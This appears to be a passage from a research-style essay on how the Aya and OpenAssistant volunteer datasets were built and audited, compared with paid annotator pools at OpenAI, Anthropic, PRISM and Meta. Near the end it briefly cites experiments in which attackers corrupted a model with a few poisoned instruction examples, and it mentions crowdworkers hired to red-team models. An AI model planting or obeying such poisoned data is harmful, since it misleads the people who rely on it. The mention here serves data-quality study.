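Some people noticed the difference between the human and automatically generated data at the time. Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024) distinguished the machine translations from about 204,000 pairs by fluent speakers, though it counted 67 languages. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, worked out from the phrase "templating and translating existing datasets" that most of the 513 million pairs were automatically generated.

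For the Collection, volunteers wrote templates in their own languages, a task a machine would have done badly. One Telugu template amounts to "How do we make ___?", with a gap for the name of a dish. The reply template has gaps for the ingredients and cooking instructions. A program fills both templates from a table of recipes, producing one prompt and reply for each dish. Earlier multilingual datasets had mostly used English templates or machine translations of them.

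Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance* lists 15 volunteer "Dataset Champions" who found open datasets in their languages, formatted them and submitted them. The datasets include Telugu riddles, Tamil stories and news in Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy.

Some sets of templates are more varied than others. A set of 13 templates for Telugu poems covers three different tasks: explaining a poem, writing one with a given meaning, and completing a partial one. The 14 templates for Telugu jokes all ask for a joke with a given title and differ mainly in their synonyms for "joke" and "title". A model probably learns much less from the joke templates, however many pairs they generate.

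Volunteers had hardly any part in the translated half of the Collection. The translation model NLLB was trained on single sentences and tends to stop abruptly when given a whole paragraph, so Singh and colleagues split each text into sentences, translated them one at a time and rejoined them. On a standard test that scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, NLLB averages 48 for translations from English into these languages, with a range of 11 to 70. Singh and colleagues call their own reading of these scores optimistic. They removed two clearly broken sets of translations, Standard Arabic in Latin script and Minangkabau in Arabic script.

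The test set provided better evidence of translation quality. Cohere paid professional annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct 200 translated prompts in each of six languages, and a second annotator checked the corrections. The share of prompts changed ranged from 41% in Arabic to 86.5% in Russian. Many of the changes were light. In French, annotators changed 84.5% of the prompts, but their edits amounted to only about 6% of the words, compared with 37% in Russian. All six languages are fairly well resourced, so the translations into smaller languages are probably worse, and nobody corrected most of those.

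Singh and colleagues also set out to exclude any dataset that could produce one-word answers. They can't have applied this rule very strictly, because the average reply is six characters long in the translated version of PAWS-Wiki, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Aya published both resources under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its early answers to volunteers had mentioned a RAIL licence, a stricter type that permits commercial use but usually forbids certain harmful applications.

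### Finding the speakers

Cohere For AI's *About Aya* (2023) appealed for people fluent in languages other than English, including teachers, linguists and "everyday citizens", and said they needed no knowledge of AI. Few Kyrgyz teachers, for example, would see an English appeal on an AI lab's website, so the project relied on people who could reach them.

Six Regional Leads, who were already active in open science projects, each covered a region of the world. They chose 84 Language Ambassadors, who had to be native speakers. Ambassadors recruited contributors, answered their questions, watched for problems in the data and picked suitable datasets. They also influenced what people wrote about. The Telugu ambassador, for example, told a newspaper that the team had included as many Sathakams as it could find. The Sathakam is a traditional form of poetry that Telugu speakers learn at school and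 that chatbots can say little about.

Aya's *Language Ambassador Guide* recommends recruiting friends and colleagues first, then holding a demonstration every week or two, because people who like the idea often have no time when they hear about it. It says ambassadors should set weekly targets and aim to finish by the end of October, two months early, in case something goes wrong. It also suggests publicly congratulating a contributor on reaching 332 contributions and asking whether they could manage 500 by the end of the following week.

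New volunteers could join a weekly meeting where organisers explained the site, showed good and bad examples, and had everyone submit a few pairs. Aya's *Start now* page gives the time as 1 pm on the US east coast, which is late evening in India and the middle of the night in Malaysia. Ambassadors ran their own sessions for people who couldn't attend. The meetings and the project's Discord server gave Aya's volunteers something like the onboarding and chat room that OpenAI gave its contractors, though OpenAI had also screened its contractors and could expect them to turn up.

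Local organisations also helped. Cohere For AI names nine partners, many of them universities or student clubs, in places such as Surat, Coimbatore and Sarawak. This may partly explain why Asia supplied 58.8% of the contributions with a single Regional Lead. Europe had two leads and 42 of the 101 languages on the original list, yet Europe, Latin America and everywhere else outside Asia and Africa together supplied only 13.8%. Singh and colleagues don't claim to know why, but one of their suggestions is that people contribute more when they feel that existing technology serves their language badly.

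At first, volunteers could sign in to Aya's site only with a Discord account, which shut out people in countries where few use Discord. When Aya added Google sign-in, registrations jumped in several new countries. The site also worked on phones, and 46% of users visited it that way.

### Points and the Aya Score

Volunteers earned two points for writing a new pair, up to three for editing an existing one, and one for giving a pair a thumbs up without changing it. They don't seem to have cared much about these rates, since the released data contains more than twice as many new pairs as edits. Aya also gave certificates and clothing to people who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions, and a Discord bot named the top ten contributors each day.

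Points reward quantity. About halfway through the project, Aya introduced a measure that also took account of quality, the Aya Score:

Aya Score = (Q − 3) × E + A × C

E is the number of edits a volunteer has made, and Q is their average rating from 1 to 5. C is the number of new pairs the volunteer has written, and A is the share of those reviewed that got a thumbs up. If Q is below 3, the edits don't count.

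Suppose a volunteer makes 200 edits with an average rating of 4.2 and writes 100 new pairs, of which reviewers like 80%. The edits contribute (4.2 − 3) × 200 = 240 and the new pairs 0.8 × 100 = 80, for a score of 320. Edits with an average rating of 3, meaning they make no noticeable difference, earn nothing, however many there are. This sensibly discourages pointless edits, but quantity can still make up for quality. A thousand edits with an average rating of 3.2 are worth 200, the same as a hundred edits all rated 5.

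After Aya introduced the score, replies became markedly longer, and volunteers submitted more new pairs and more edits. Singh and colleagues attribute these changes to the score, which may well have contributed, since reviewers' opinions now counted and Aya's instructions favoured full answers. But everyone got the score at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and other things were changing as well.

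Volunteers were active on only five days on average, so many of the people writing after the score was introduced can't have been there before it. The mix of languages could also have shifted. Yoruba replies are on average about 26 times as long as their prompts, while Japanese replies are shorter than theirs, so a month with more Yoruba contributions would raise the overall average even if nobody wrote differently. The ambassadors were also pushing for more contributions as their October target and the end of the year approached, which might explain the higher volume even if the score had no effect. Aya could have separated these explanations by comparing the same volunteers before and after, or by giving the score to half of the languages first.

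It's also unclear how much the extra length improved the data. Edits made replies 25% longer on average, and 40% longer where the original author was a volunteer. Longer pairs tended to get more approval, but the correlation was only 0.27, so length accounts for about 7% of the variation in approval. Some of that correlation may be due to reviewers following the instruction to prefer fuller answers.

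### Interruptions and gaps in the checks

Most volunteers were busiest just after joining and then gradually stopped contributing, and only a small fraction stayed for the whole project. Others wanted to do more, but power cuts and bad connections ended some people's video meetings early. Burmese started with 35 keen volunteers, but contributions stopped suddenly because of the civil war in Myanmar, and the team withdrew. By then, Burmese had enough pairs to be included in the dataset. The Armenian ambassador also had to leave because of a conflict, and Armenian is not in the dataset.

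War can also disrupt the work of a company that pays its annotators, but the company can usually look for replacements elsewhere and offer them money. Aya could offer volunteers a T-shirt, but couldn't always send one. Couriers wouldn't deliver to Somalia or Yemen, and sending one shirt to Palestine would have cost 294 US dollars.

The Aya platform had no flag for toxic or offensive text, whereas any OpenAssistant volunteer could red-flag a message. Singh and colleagues thought the risk was fairly low because volunteers reviewed one another's work, and noted that nobody reported any hateful content in eight months. That is somewhat reassuring, but it would be more so if the platform had given volunteers a button for reporting such content.

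No one could correct a pair's language label either. If a volunteer who had signed up for both Hausa and English wrote in Hausa while the site was set to English, the pair stayed labelled as English. A few such mistakes hardly matter in a language with thousands of pairs, but eight would make up a tenth of the Kurdish data.

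## Who the contributors were, compared with paid annotators

Most volunteers in both projects were men, and most were young. The skew looks stronger in OpenAssistant, but its figures come from a survey announced on its Discord server, which received 270 answers, from about 2% of its contributors. Aya asked everyone who signed up.

### OpenAssistant's survey

Köpf and colleagues report that 89.1% of contributors identified as male and that the median age was 26. Respondents varied much more in education, knowledge of AI and reasons for joining. About 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before, and over 95% were glad they had taken part.

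The survey mainly reached people who were on Discord around the time of the announcement, and Köpf and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer. The 270 respondents are therefore not a random sample, and the share of men could be off by more than the roughly four percentage points expected from a random sample that size. This selection affects some of the figures more than others.

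The survey's share of men is probably not far off. Even if everyone else was only half as likely as men to answer, men would still make up about 80% of contributors. The median age is less certain, because Discord is most popular with young people, and an older volunteer who only used the website might never have heard of the survey. The share of newcomers to open-source work is probably too low, because someone who tried a few tasks out of curiosity is less likely to have joined the Discord server than someone who already worked on such projects regularly.

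Self-selection distorts the satisfaction figure most. People who disliked the tasks could stop, and few of them would have stayed to fill in a survey. The 258 respondents who were glad to have contributed are little evidence of how the other 13,000 or so people felt.

The survey was biased towards active contributors, who also wrote more of the data, so it may describe the author of a typical message better than it describes a typical contributor.

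OpenAI had put nearly the same questions to its InstructGPT contractors, 19 of whom answered.

| Statement | OpenAssistant volunteers who agreed | InstructGPT contractors who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| It was clear what to do | 81% | 100% |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62% | 95% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41% | 32% |
| Overall, I'm glad I did this | 96% | 100% |

The paid contractors surveyed by Ouyang and colleagues were more enthusiastic about the work than OpenAssistant's volunteers. The sample of nineteen contractors is small, and they may have flattered their client even though the survey was anonymous. But they did have better support. They appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were, while only 59% of the volunteers felt they could always ask for help. Over a third of the volunteers didn't call the tasks enjoyable, yet almost all were glad to have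 contributed, which suggests that many of them cared more about the cause than about the work itself.

### Aya's registration form

Aya's registration form had fields for gender, age range, country, languages and dialects. Of the 2,997 people who registered, 68.1% identified as male and 28.5% as female, and over two thirds were between 18 and 35. They lived in 119 countries, with 346 in India and only one each in Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan.

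These figures are better than a voluntary survey's because they don't depend on who chose to answer, but they include everyone who opened an account, and many of those people did little or nothing afterwards. Singh and colleagues report an average of 24.75 annotators per language, which comes to about 1,600 across 65 languages. The number of different people must be lower, because some wrote in several languages. Of the 130 English annotators, 95 were writing in a second language. Nearly half of the registered users, and perhaps more, therefore seem to have nothing in the released data. Singh and colleagues don't break down the active group by gender or age, so it could be more balanced or more male than the registration figures suggest, depending on whether women were more or less likely than men to keep contributing.

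Asian languages account for 58.8% of contributions to Aya, and African languages for 27.4%. Singh and colleagues grouped languages by where they come from or are widely spoken, so a Tamil speaker's contributions from Toronto count towards Asia. The shares are good evidence that Aya reached speakers of Asian and African languages, but they don't show how many of them live in Asia or Africa.

Singh and colleagues describe the volunteers' motives as community, identity and social justice. The ambassador for Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, planned to use the data at hackathons in 2024 to build voice-to-text apps for people who can't read. More than one volunteer wrote prompts with their grandparents. A volunteer's motives probably influence what they write. Someone who wants to preserve a language may well write about festivals and proverbs, while someone who wants a free alternative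 to ChatGPT may ask for help with Python.

### When a few people write most of the data

A well-balanced group of contributors can still produce lopsided data if a few of them do most of the writing. Suppose a project has 100 volunteers, 70 men and 30 women. Most of them write 10 pairs each, but in two of the cases below, two enthusiasts write 1,000 each.

| Who the enthusiasts are | Pairs by men | Pairs by women | Women's share |
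|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (everyone writes 10) | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Two men | 2,680 | 300 | 10% |
| Two women | 700 | 2,280 | 77% |

Registration data would show 30% women in every case. In the last two, the share of the data written by women depends almost entirely on the gender of the enthusiasts, so recruiting another 20 women would hardly change it.

Aya also relied on a few contributors in many languages. The median language had 15 annotators, and in 12 languages five people or fewer wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi each depended on one person. Work was spread most evenly in Malagasy, Tamil, Nepali, Hindi, English and Portuguese. Malagasy also has more pairs than any other language, so a large dataset doesn't have to come from a few very active contributors.

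Singh and colleagues worry that Aya's data for some languages represents one person's opinions and priorities, or a narrow part of a culture. The French data, for example, might cover the food and history of France but have little on Québec, Togo or Senegal. The Malay data has nothing in the regional dialects common in some Malaysian states. Aya also relied on speakers of the same language to check one another's work, but Sindhi had only one active annotator, so nobody could check that person's work.

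OpenAssistant also had a small number of very heavy contributors, and Köpf and colleagues expect these contributors' values and interests to be over-represented. They add that some people may have used automated techniques to enter data, in which case a few of the most productive accounts could have been partly run by scripts. They suggest giving people a topic, such as a random Wikipedia page, so that the subjects depend less on what the heaviest contributors like to talk about, though those contributors would still be writing about them.

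Paid data can be just as concentrated. Fifty-six contractors made the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, and the top five supplied about half of it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that the AI company Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to try to make its models say harmful things, and that about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic's researchers reanalysed their data to allow for this and found no significant difference in their main results, so concentration isn't always harmful. But a small group can probably test a model's defences more easily than it can represent a population's preferences.

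The way a company pays annotators can make their contributions more concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a group of about 30 regular workers who compared replies from Anthropic's models. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that pays by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons, because they took on more work and had a financial reason to finish conversations quickly. Leaderboard points give volunteers a similar reason to favour quantity.

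### The paid groups

OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors found roughly equal numbers of men and women, but its percentages are based on very few people. The published shares by nationality are consistent with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About half of the contractors answered, a much higher response rate than OpenAssistant's. *LaMDA* (2022) reports an even higher rate, 86%, among the 106 participants who held conversations for Google's chatbot, though people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

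Bai and colleagues surveyed their regular group and a larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers in the US, who mostly did occasional work trying to provoke harmful replies. The larger pool was 82% White and much older than either group of volunteers.

In a later project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to recruit a wider range of people. They paid 1,500 participants £9 an hour to talk to language models and score the replies, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research studies. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries, with quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of people. Their participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

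*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta. Meta hired 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Of these, 2,215 belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

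| Group | People described | Method | Men | Age | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant volunteers | 270 of over 13,500 | Survey announced on Discord | 89% | Median 26 | 41% new to open-source projects |
| Aya volunteers | 2,997 registered users | Registration form | 68% | Over two thirds aged 18–35 | Living in 119 countries |
| InstructGPT contractors | 19 of about 40 | Voluntary survey | 50% | 74% under 35 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American |
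| Anthropic's larger pool | 115 | Anonymous survey | 47% | 25% under 35 | 82% White |
| Anthropic's regular workers | 28 | Anonymous survey | 54% | 46% under 35 | 68% White |
| PRISM participants | 1,500 | Survey before the task, with recruitment quotas | Balanced where possible | Matched to the census in the UK and US | Born in 75 countries |
| Community Alignment annotators | 3,603 | Hiring, with balanced subsets | Balanced for 2,215 people | Balanced for 2,215 people | Five countries |

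OpenAssistant stands out for its share of men. On age, the volunteers look much like OpenAI's contractors and quite unlike Anthropic's larger pool.

PRISM and Community Alignment also spread the work fairly evenly among participants. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, and the mean, calculated from the totals, is 65. If a few people had done most of the work, the mean would be far above the median.

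We can learn little from these groups about the annotators behind today's commercial assistants. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose about their training, found that OpenAI had published no further information about its annotators for GPT-4 or later work. The volunteer projects therefore look bad partly because they published figures that companies now withhold.

### How much the mix of people matters

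Who the annotators are matters most when they have to decide for themselves what a good reply is. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers use their common sense to define "helpful" and "harmless". OpenAssistant gave its volunteers more guidance, but they still chose what to ask and which of two acceptable replies they preferred.

Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider.

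The researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics people raised. About 11% of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for instance, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people's interests also overlapped a great deal. In 84% of the clusters of similar prompts, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be.

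People from different places also preferred different models. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B placed seven lower among those in Asia. These models date from 2023 and their exact positions no longer matter, but a difference of seven places among 21 models is large. Some of it is probably noise, since random samples of 100 participants also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

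Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone:

- When 100 American men chose, the American population as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when a representative 100 chose.
- When 100 White Americans chose, the population as a whole was slightly better off than under the representative group, but people who weren't White were worse off. An average can hide a loss to a minority.
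- Smaller groups were likelier to pick a model that people liked less. The smallest had 10 members, at least twice as many as wrote all the data in any of Aya's 12 most concentrated languages.

Even the best choice left many people unsatisfied. When the most popular model in the US appeared beside three others, it had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite, compared with 25% if all four were equally good.

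Zhang and colleagues studied differences within countries. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the five countries where Community Alignment's annotators live. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies that reflected different values. For someone grieving, one reply might draw on religious faith while another offers secular comfort. The researchers placed people on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

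In every country, people were spread widely across both scales, but the English replies of 21 language models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. So a project with volunteers from 119 countries could still miss much of the variation within each country if those volunteers were mostly young, online and keen on technology.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the replies shown to annotators often lack diverse values, which better recruitment can't fix because annotators can only choose among the replies they see. When an ordinary model wrote four replies to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. In training experiments, models could then learn preferences that they had failed to learn from PRISM's original replies. A model acted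 as the judge in those experiments, so they show what a model can learn rather than what people want.

OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers. Those replies may have varied more than samples from a single model would, but the same narrow group both wrote and ranked them.

Other evidence suggests that demographics matter less than this implies. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined how people labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between the tweets accounted for about 92% of the variation in labels, and annotators' demographics and random error accounted for the other 8%. Gender and age made no significant difference. Annotators from Africa, however, were much less likely to call a tweet sexist, with an odds ratio of 0.06. If an annotator from the comparison group had a 50% chance of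 calling a particular tweet sexist, one from Africa would have about a 6% chance. An effect that large is consistent with the 8% figure if few of the annotators were African, but it would matter a great deal to a project that took all its labels from one region.

The results also depend on the type of question. PRISM's participants largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving each an average importance of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average, with a wide spread. Many of the volunteers' prompts, such as why we can't divide by zero, have answers that don't depend on anyone's values. The skew in OpenAssistant's contributors probably did less harm to those answers than to the choice of topics and to replies about religion, family or politics.

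This is a guess, because OpenAssistant's data doesn't record its contributors' gender or age, so nobody can check whether men and women wrote about different things. Aya's data allows such checks, since a separate table in the release lists annotators' gender, age range and country by contributor code. Kirk and colleagues went further and linked every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

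### Whether paying would have helped

Defenders of volunteer projects can argue that representativeness depends on recruitment and has little to do with pay, and the record mostly supports them. When Zhang and colleagues list earlier datasets with unrepresentative annotators, they cite both OpenAssistant's volunteers and Anthropic's paid crowdworkers. OpenAI paid the people who labelled data for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and those who answered its survey were more likely to be White and American. In 2022, it also paid the InstructGPT contractors, and over half of those who answered its survey were Southeast Asian. Aya, which did not pay its volunteers, had registered users in more countries than PRISM's participants were born in.

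Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked about cultural groups only indirectly in its screening test. Volunteer projects may not face this limit on employers.

Still, money makes some kinds of recruitment much easier. A paid study with quotas can stop accepting Americans once it has enough and spend the rest of its budget on finding people elsewhere. A volunteer project can set quotas too, but it would be turning away free work with no guarantee that anyone else will come. Pay also brings in people who can't afford to work for nothing. Singh and colleagues suggest that the cost of people's time may be one reason some regions contributed so much more to Aya than others.

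Interest in AI is harder to balance than gender or nationality. OpenAssistant could have reached more women by advertising in other places, but its volunteers would still have been people willing to spend their free time training a chatbot. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour, which gave people a reason to take part even if they had no interest in AI. About 10% of its participants said they weren't familiar with language models at all.

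## What audits of the released data found about quality and moderation

Both teams checked their own data. OpenAssistant's researchers ran a toxicity detector over the messages, and it rated the ones moderators had deleted as more toxic than the ones they kept. Aya's researchers counted reviewers' votes and found that reviewers preferred volunteers' writing to automatically produced pairs. Neither team measured how many bad examples remained in the release.

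### Toxicity in OpenAssistant's messages

Köpf and colleagues scored OASST1 messages with Detoxify, a free program that rates six kinds of toxicity from 0 to 100%. They limited the analysis to five languages that Detoxify supports (English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian), which cover over 83% of OASST1. They also left out unfinished trees, because moderators might still have deleted messages from them. Of the remaining 74,781 messages, volunteers or moderators had rejected 3,422 and kept 71,359.

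| Average Detoxify score | Deleted messages | Retained messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.6% | 1.0% | 4.7 |
| Obscenity | 2.0% | 0.6% | 3.4 |
| Threats | 0.4% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| Insults | 2.1% | 0.7% | 2.9 |
| Attacks on an identity | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.4 |
| Sexually explicit text | 1.4% | 0.2% | 7.9 |

The deleted messages score higher in all six Detoxify categories, and the groups are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Because Detoxify's scores don't depend on the volunteers' votes, this is decent independent evidence that, on average, moderation removed worse text than it kept.

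Köpf and colleagues say the difference shows that their moderation was effective. To establish that, they would need to know what share of the harmful messages moderation caught and what share of the deleted messages deserved deletion, neither of which can be calculated from averages.

An average score of 1% among the retained messages is consistent with very different distributions. Every message might score about 1%, in which case there is probably nothing to worry about. Or about 700 messages might score close to 100% while the rest score almost nothing. In that case, by the same arithmetic, the deleted group would contain about 160 highly toxic messages, and moderation would have caught fewer than one in five. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, since a detector usually gives harmless text a small score rather than zero, but the published averages don't rule out the second.

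The low average for deleted messages also shows that toxicity wasn't the usual reason for deletion. Köpf and colleagues mention factual errors and poor grammar as other possible reasons, and some messages were deleted only because they were below a deleted message in the tree. Detoxify scores can't be used to check whether an answer deleted as wrong was actually wrong.

Filtering by Detoxify's scores would also miss a lot of harmful text. A polite, well-written reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine would probably get a very low score. Köpf and colleagues compared Detoxify's scores with volunteers' labels on 115,153 messages. Each of the volunteers' three labels (hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate text) correlated with at least one of Detoxify's categories, and each category correlated with at least one label. This suggests that the volunteers and the software detected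 some of the same things, but it doesn't show which was right when they disagreed. Köpf and colleagues concluded that scores like Detoxify's aren't enough on their own to decide what belongs in a dataset.

A better test would be for people to read a random sample of the retained messages. If they read 300 and found none harmful, they could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of all retained messages were harmful. They could also check the deletions, because OpenAssistant released a file of the messages it had filtered out as spam. Köpf and colleagues accept that unsafe text may remain and recommend their models only for academic research.

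### Why Aya's clean record is weak evidence

Nobody reported any hateful text during Aya's eight months of collection, but the platform had no flag for it, so reporting any would have taken volunteers extra effort.

Suppose that volunteers had submitted 20 offensive pairs, that other volunteers saw half of them, and that one in ten of those who saw one wrote to an organiser. Each pair would then have a 5% chance of being reported, and there would be a 36% chance of no reports at all. With a report button that eight in ten people pressed, the chance of no reports would be less than one in 10,000, so a lack of reports would have been strong evidence that there were few offensive pairs. Aya had no such button, so it could easily have contained 20 of them without anyone reporting one.

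Peer review wouldn't necessarily have removed an offensive pair either. A reviewer could give it a thumbs down, rewrite it, and probably think the problem was solved. But Aya released every pair that volunteers wrote from scratch, so the offensive original would have gone into the dataset along with the clean version.

Volunteers also disagree about what is offensive. Singh and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for a definition of "woke", and mention that political campaign messages could offend some readers and not others. More worryingly, they cite experiments in which attackers corrupted a model by adding very few examples to its instruction data. Researchers have rarely seen this outside experiments, but a toxicity flag wouldn't help much against it, because an attacker would write pairs that look innocent.

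Aya could have run Detoxify as OpenAssistant did, but OpenAssistant's check covered only five of Aya's 65 languages, so someone would have to read the text in languages such as Malagasy or Yoruba.

### What Aya's votes measure

Singh and colleagues published a measure of quality, the approval ratio, which is the number of thumbs up divided by total votes. They calculated it for the 40 source datasets with at least 20 votes, then averaged the results for each type of source.

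| Source of the pairs | Average approval ratio |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' original pairs | 0.81 |
| Machine translations | 0.70 |
| Templates | 0.66 |
| xP3, the older multilingual dataset | 0.50 |

The ranking is encouraging for Aya because speakers of the languages preferred what volunteers had written. The figures for individual datasets are unreliable because 20 votes is a very small sample. A dataset with a true ratio of 0.70 could easily score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. The averages are more reliable, and the gap between 0.81 and 0.50 is probably too large to be noise.

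It is odd, though, that machine translations did so well with volunteers, who approved 70% of the translated pairs they voted on, when the professionals who corrected translated prompts for Cohere changed 70% of them on average. The two groups saw different texts, and the professionals had instructions to fix any phrase that sounded too literal, so many of their changes were small. Volunteers may also have voted mostly in languages that NLLB translates well. Even so, the contrast suggests that volunteers often gave a thumbs up to pairs they found good enough but not flawless.

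If reviewers were equally lenient with every source, the scores would be too high but the ranking of sources would stay the same. Bias towards one source would be a bigger problem. Reviewers were volunteers judging other volunteers' work, and in a small language group they may have recognised a friend's writing. Aya had also warned them that the translations on the site were bad, which could have made them stricter with anything that looked translated.

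Length is another possible bias, since reviewers tended to favour longer pairs and volunteers' replies were considerably longer than those in xP3 or the Aya Collection. If the correlation of 0.27 between length and approval holds for individual votes, a pair one standard deviation longer than average would be approved roughly 12 percentage points more often. Volunteers' pairs would have to be about two and a half standard deviations longer than xP3's to explain the whole 31-point gap, so length probably explains only part of it.

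Favoring longer answers is partly justified, because Aya wanted data that teaches models to answer in full sentences, and a one-word answer is worse for that purpose even when it's correct. But a vote doesn't show whether a longer reply explains more or is just padded.

A ratio of 0.81 also means that roughly one vote in five on pairs written by volunteers was a thumbs down. If the pairs that reviewers saw were typical, volunteers would have voted down about 26,000 of the 138,844 original pairs. The dataset includes all of these without marking them, though some have a corrected version beside them.

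### Faults that turned up on reading the data

The largest fault that Singh and colleagues describe is a set of 3,684 text extracts that one person submitted with no accompanying instructions. They make up 1.8% of the Aya Dataset but could be a much larger share of a single language. English has only about 4,200 pairs, so if a third of the extracts were in English, they would make up more than a quarter of the English data.

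Peer review understandably let these entries through. Each could be fluent, correct and reasonably long, and a volunteer who had never heard of instruction data might not notice that the instruction was missing. Reviewers also saw only one pair at a time. Anyone who looked at the same person's entries together would have quickly spotted the pattern. This is a reason to check contributors as well as messages, as OpenAssistant's moderators did with the Trollboard. Developers can still do this with Aya, because each pair has a code for its contributor.

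In French, a reply about "a teacher" has to choose a gender or give both forms, and Aya's volunteers were supposed to give both. Singh and colleagues suspect that reviewers approved existing pairs that assumed the person was a man or a woman, because the grammar was correct. A model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn to make the same assumption.

The organisers noticed these faults by chance, so the overall rate can't be estimated from them. That would take a random sample. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of multilingual datasets collected from the web, shows how this could work. Its auditors labelled 100 sentences in each language they covered, then averaged the results twice, once with every language weighted equally and once with each language weighted by the amount of data it had.

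The choice of average would matter a great deal for Aya. If languages were weighted by the size of their data, Malagasy would count about 185 times as much as Kurdish, so the overall figure could be excellent even if the Kurdish data was useless. Weighting languages equally would reveal the problem, but the average would be less representative of the data used to train a model.

An audit of this size would be feasible for Aya. A hundred pairs in each of 65 languages is 6,500 pairs, or about 3% of the dataset. The result for any one language would be rough. If 80 of 100 pairs were good, the true share could be from about 71% to 87%. *Quality at a Glance* also warns that non-experts did some of its labelling. For Sindhi, where a single volunteer wrote all the data, a rough figure from someone else would still be a big improvement.

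### Text pasted from chatbots

Readers can usually recognise an insult or a missing instruction, but they can't always tell when ChatGPT wrote a reply. OpenAssistant searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT, but this could catch only carelessly pasted replies, because ChatGPT can answer ordinary questions without using those phrases.

The detectors available in 2023 weren't much of an alternative. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested one of them, GPTZero, on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, and it detected six. They also note that OpenAI's detector caught only 26% of texts written by language models.

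They built a better detector for a single task, to find out how often paid workers used chatbots. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts from a medical journal, at one dollar per summary. In the instructions, the researchers said they would inspect some of the work but didn't mention chatbots. They trained the detector on summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It classified 99% of test examples correctly.

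The detector classified 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written. With a stricter threshold of 98% confidence, it classified 15 (33%) as machine-written. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% for the first figure and 20% to 45% for the second.

Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and under the stricter threshold the detector classified all five as human. That's reassuring but not very informative, since a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of human texts would still classify all five as human about 24% of the time. The pasted summaries are better evidence. Some workers had only pasted in parts of the abstract, but 13 pasted summaries shared little text with it, and the detector flagged 10 of them.

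A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gave the same kind of task to 168 paid workers on Prolific that July. Of these, 53% copied and pasted, compared with 89% on Mechanical Turk. The detector flagged 55% of the summaries by people who had copied text and 9% of the others, or about a third overall, which is broadly similar to the Mechanical Turk result.

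Both studies chose a task that is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, and neither told workers not to use one. Their results therefore show how often workers use chatbots when nobody tries to prevent it. OpenAssistant banned chatbot use and let volunteers skip any task that bored them, so its rate was probably lower. But its leaderboards rewarded people for writing a lot, and a few of its heaviest contributors could have pasted in many chatbot replies.

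OpenAssistant's rate would be hard to measure with the same method. Veselovsky and colleagues trained their detector on human summaries written before ChatGPT, while OpenAssistant's first messages date from several weeks after ChatGPT's release. A researcher could instead have the ChatGPT of early 2023 answer OpenAssistant's prompts and look for replies that closely resemble its answers. This would require access to that old model or a stock of its output.

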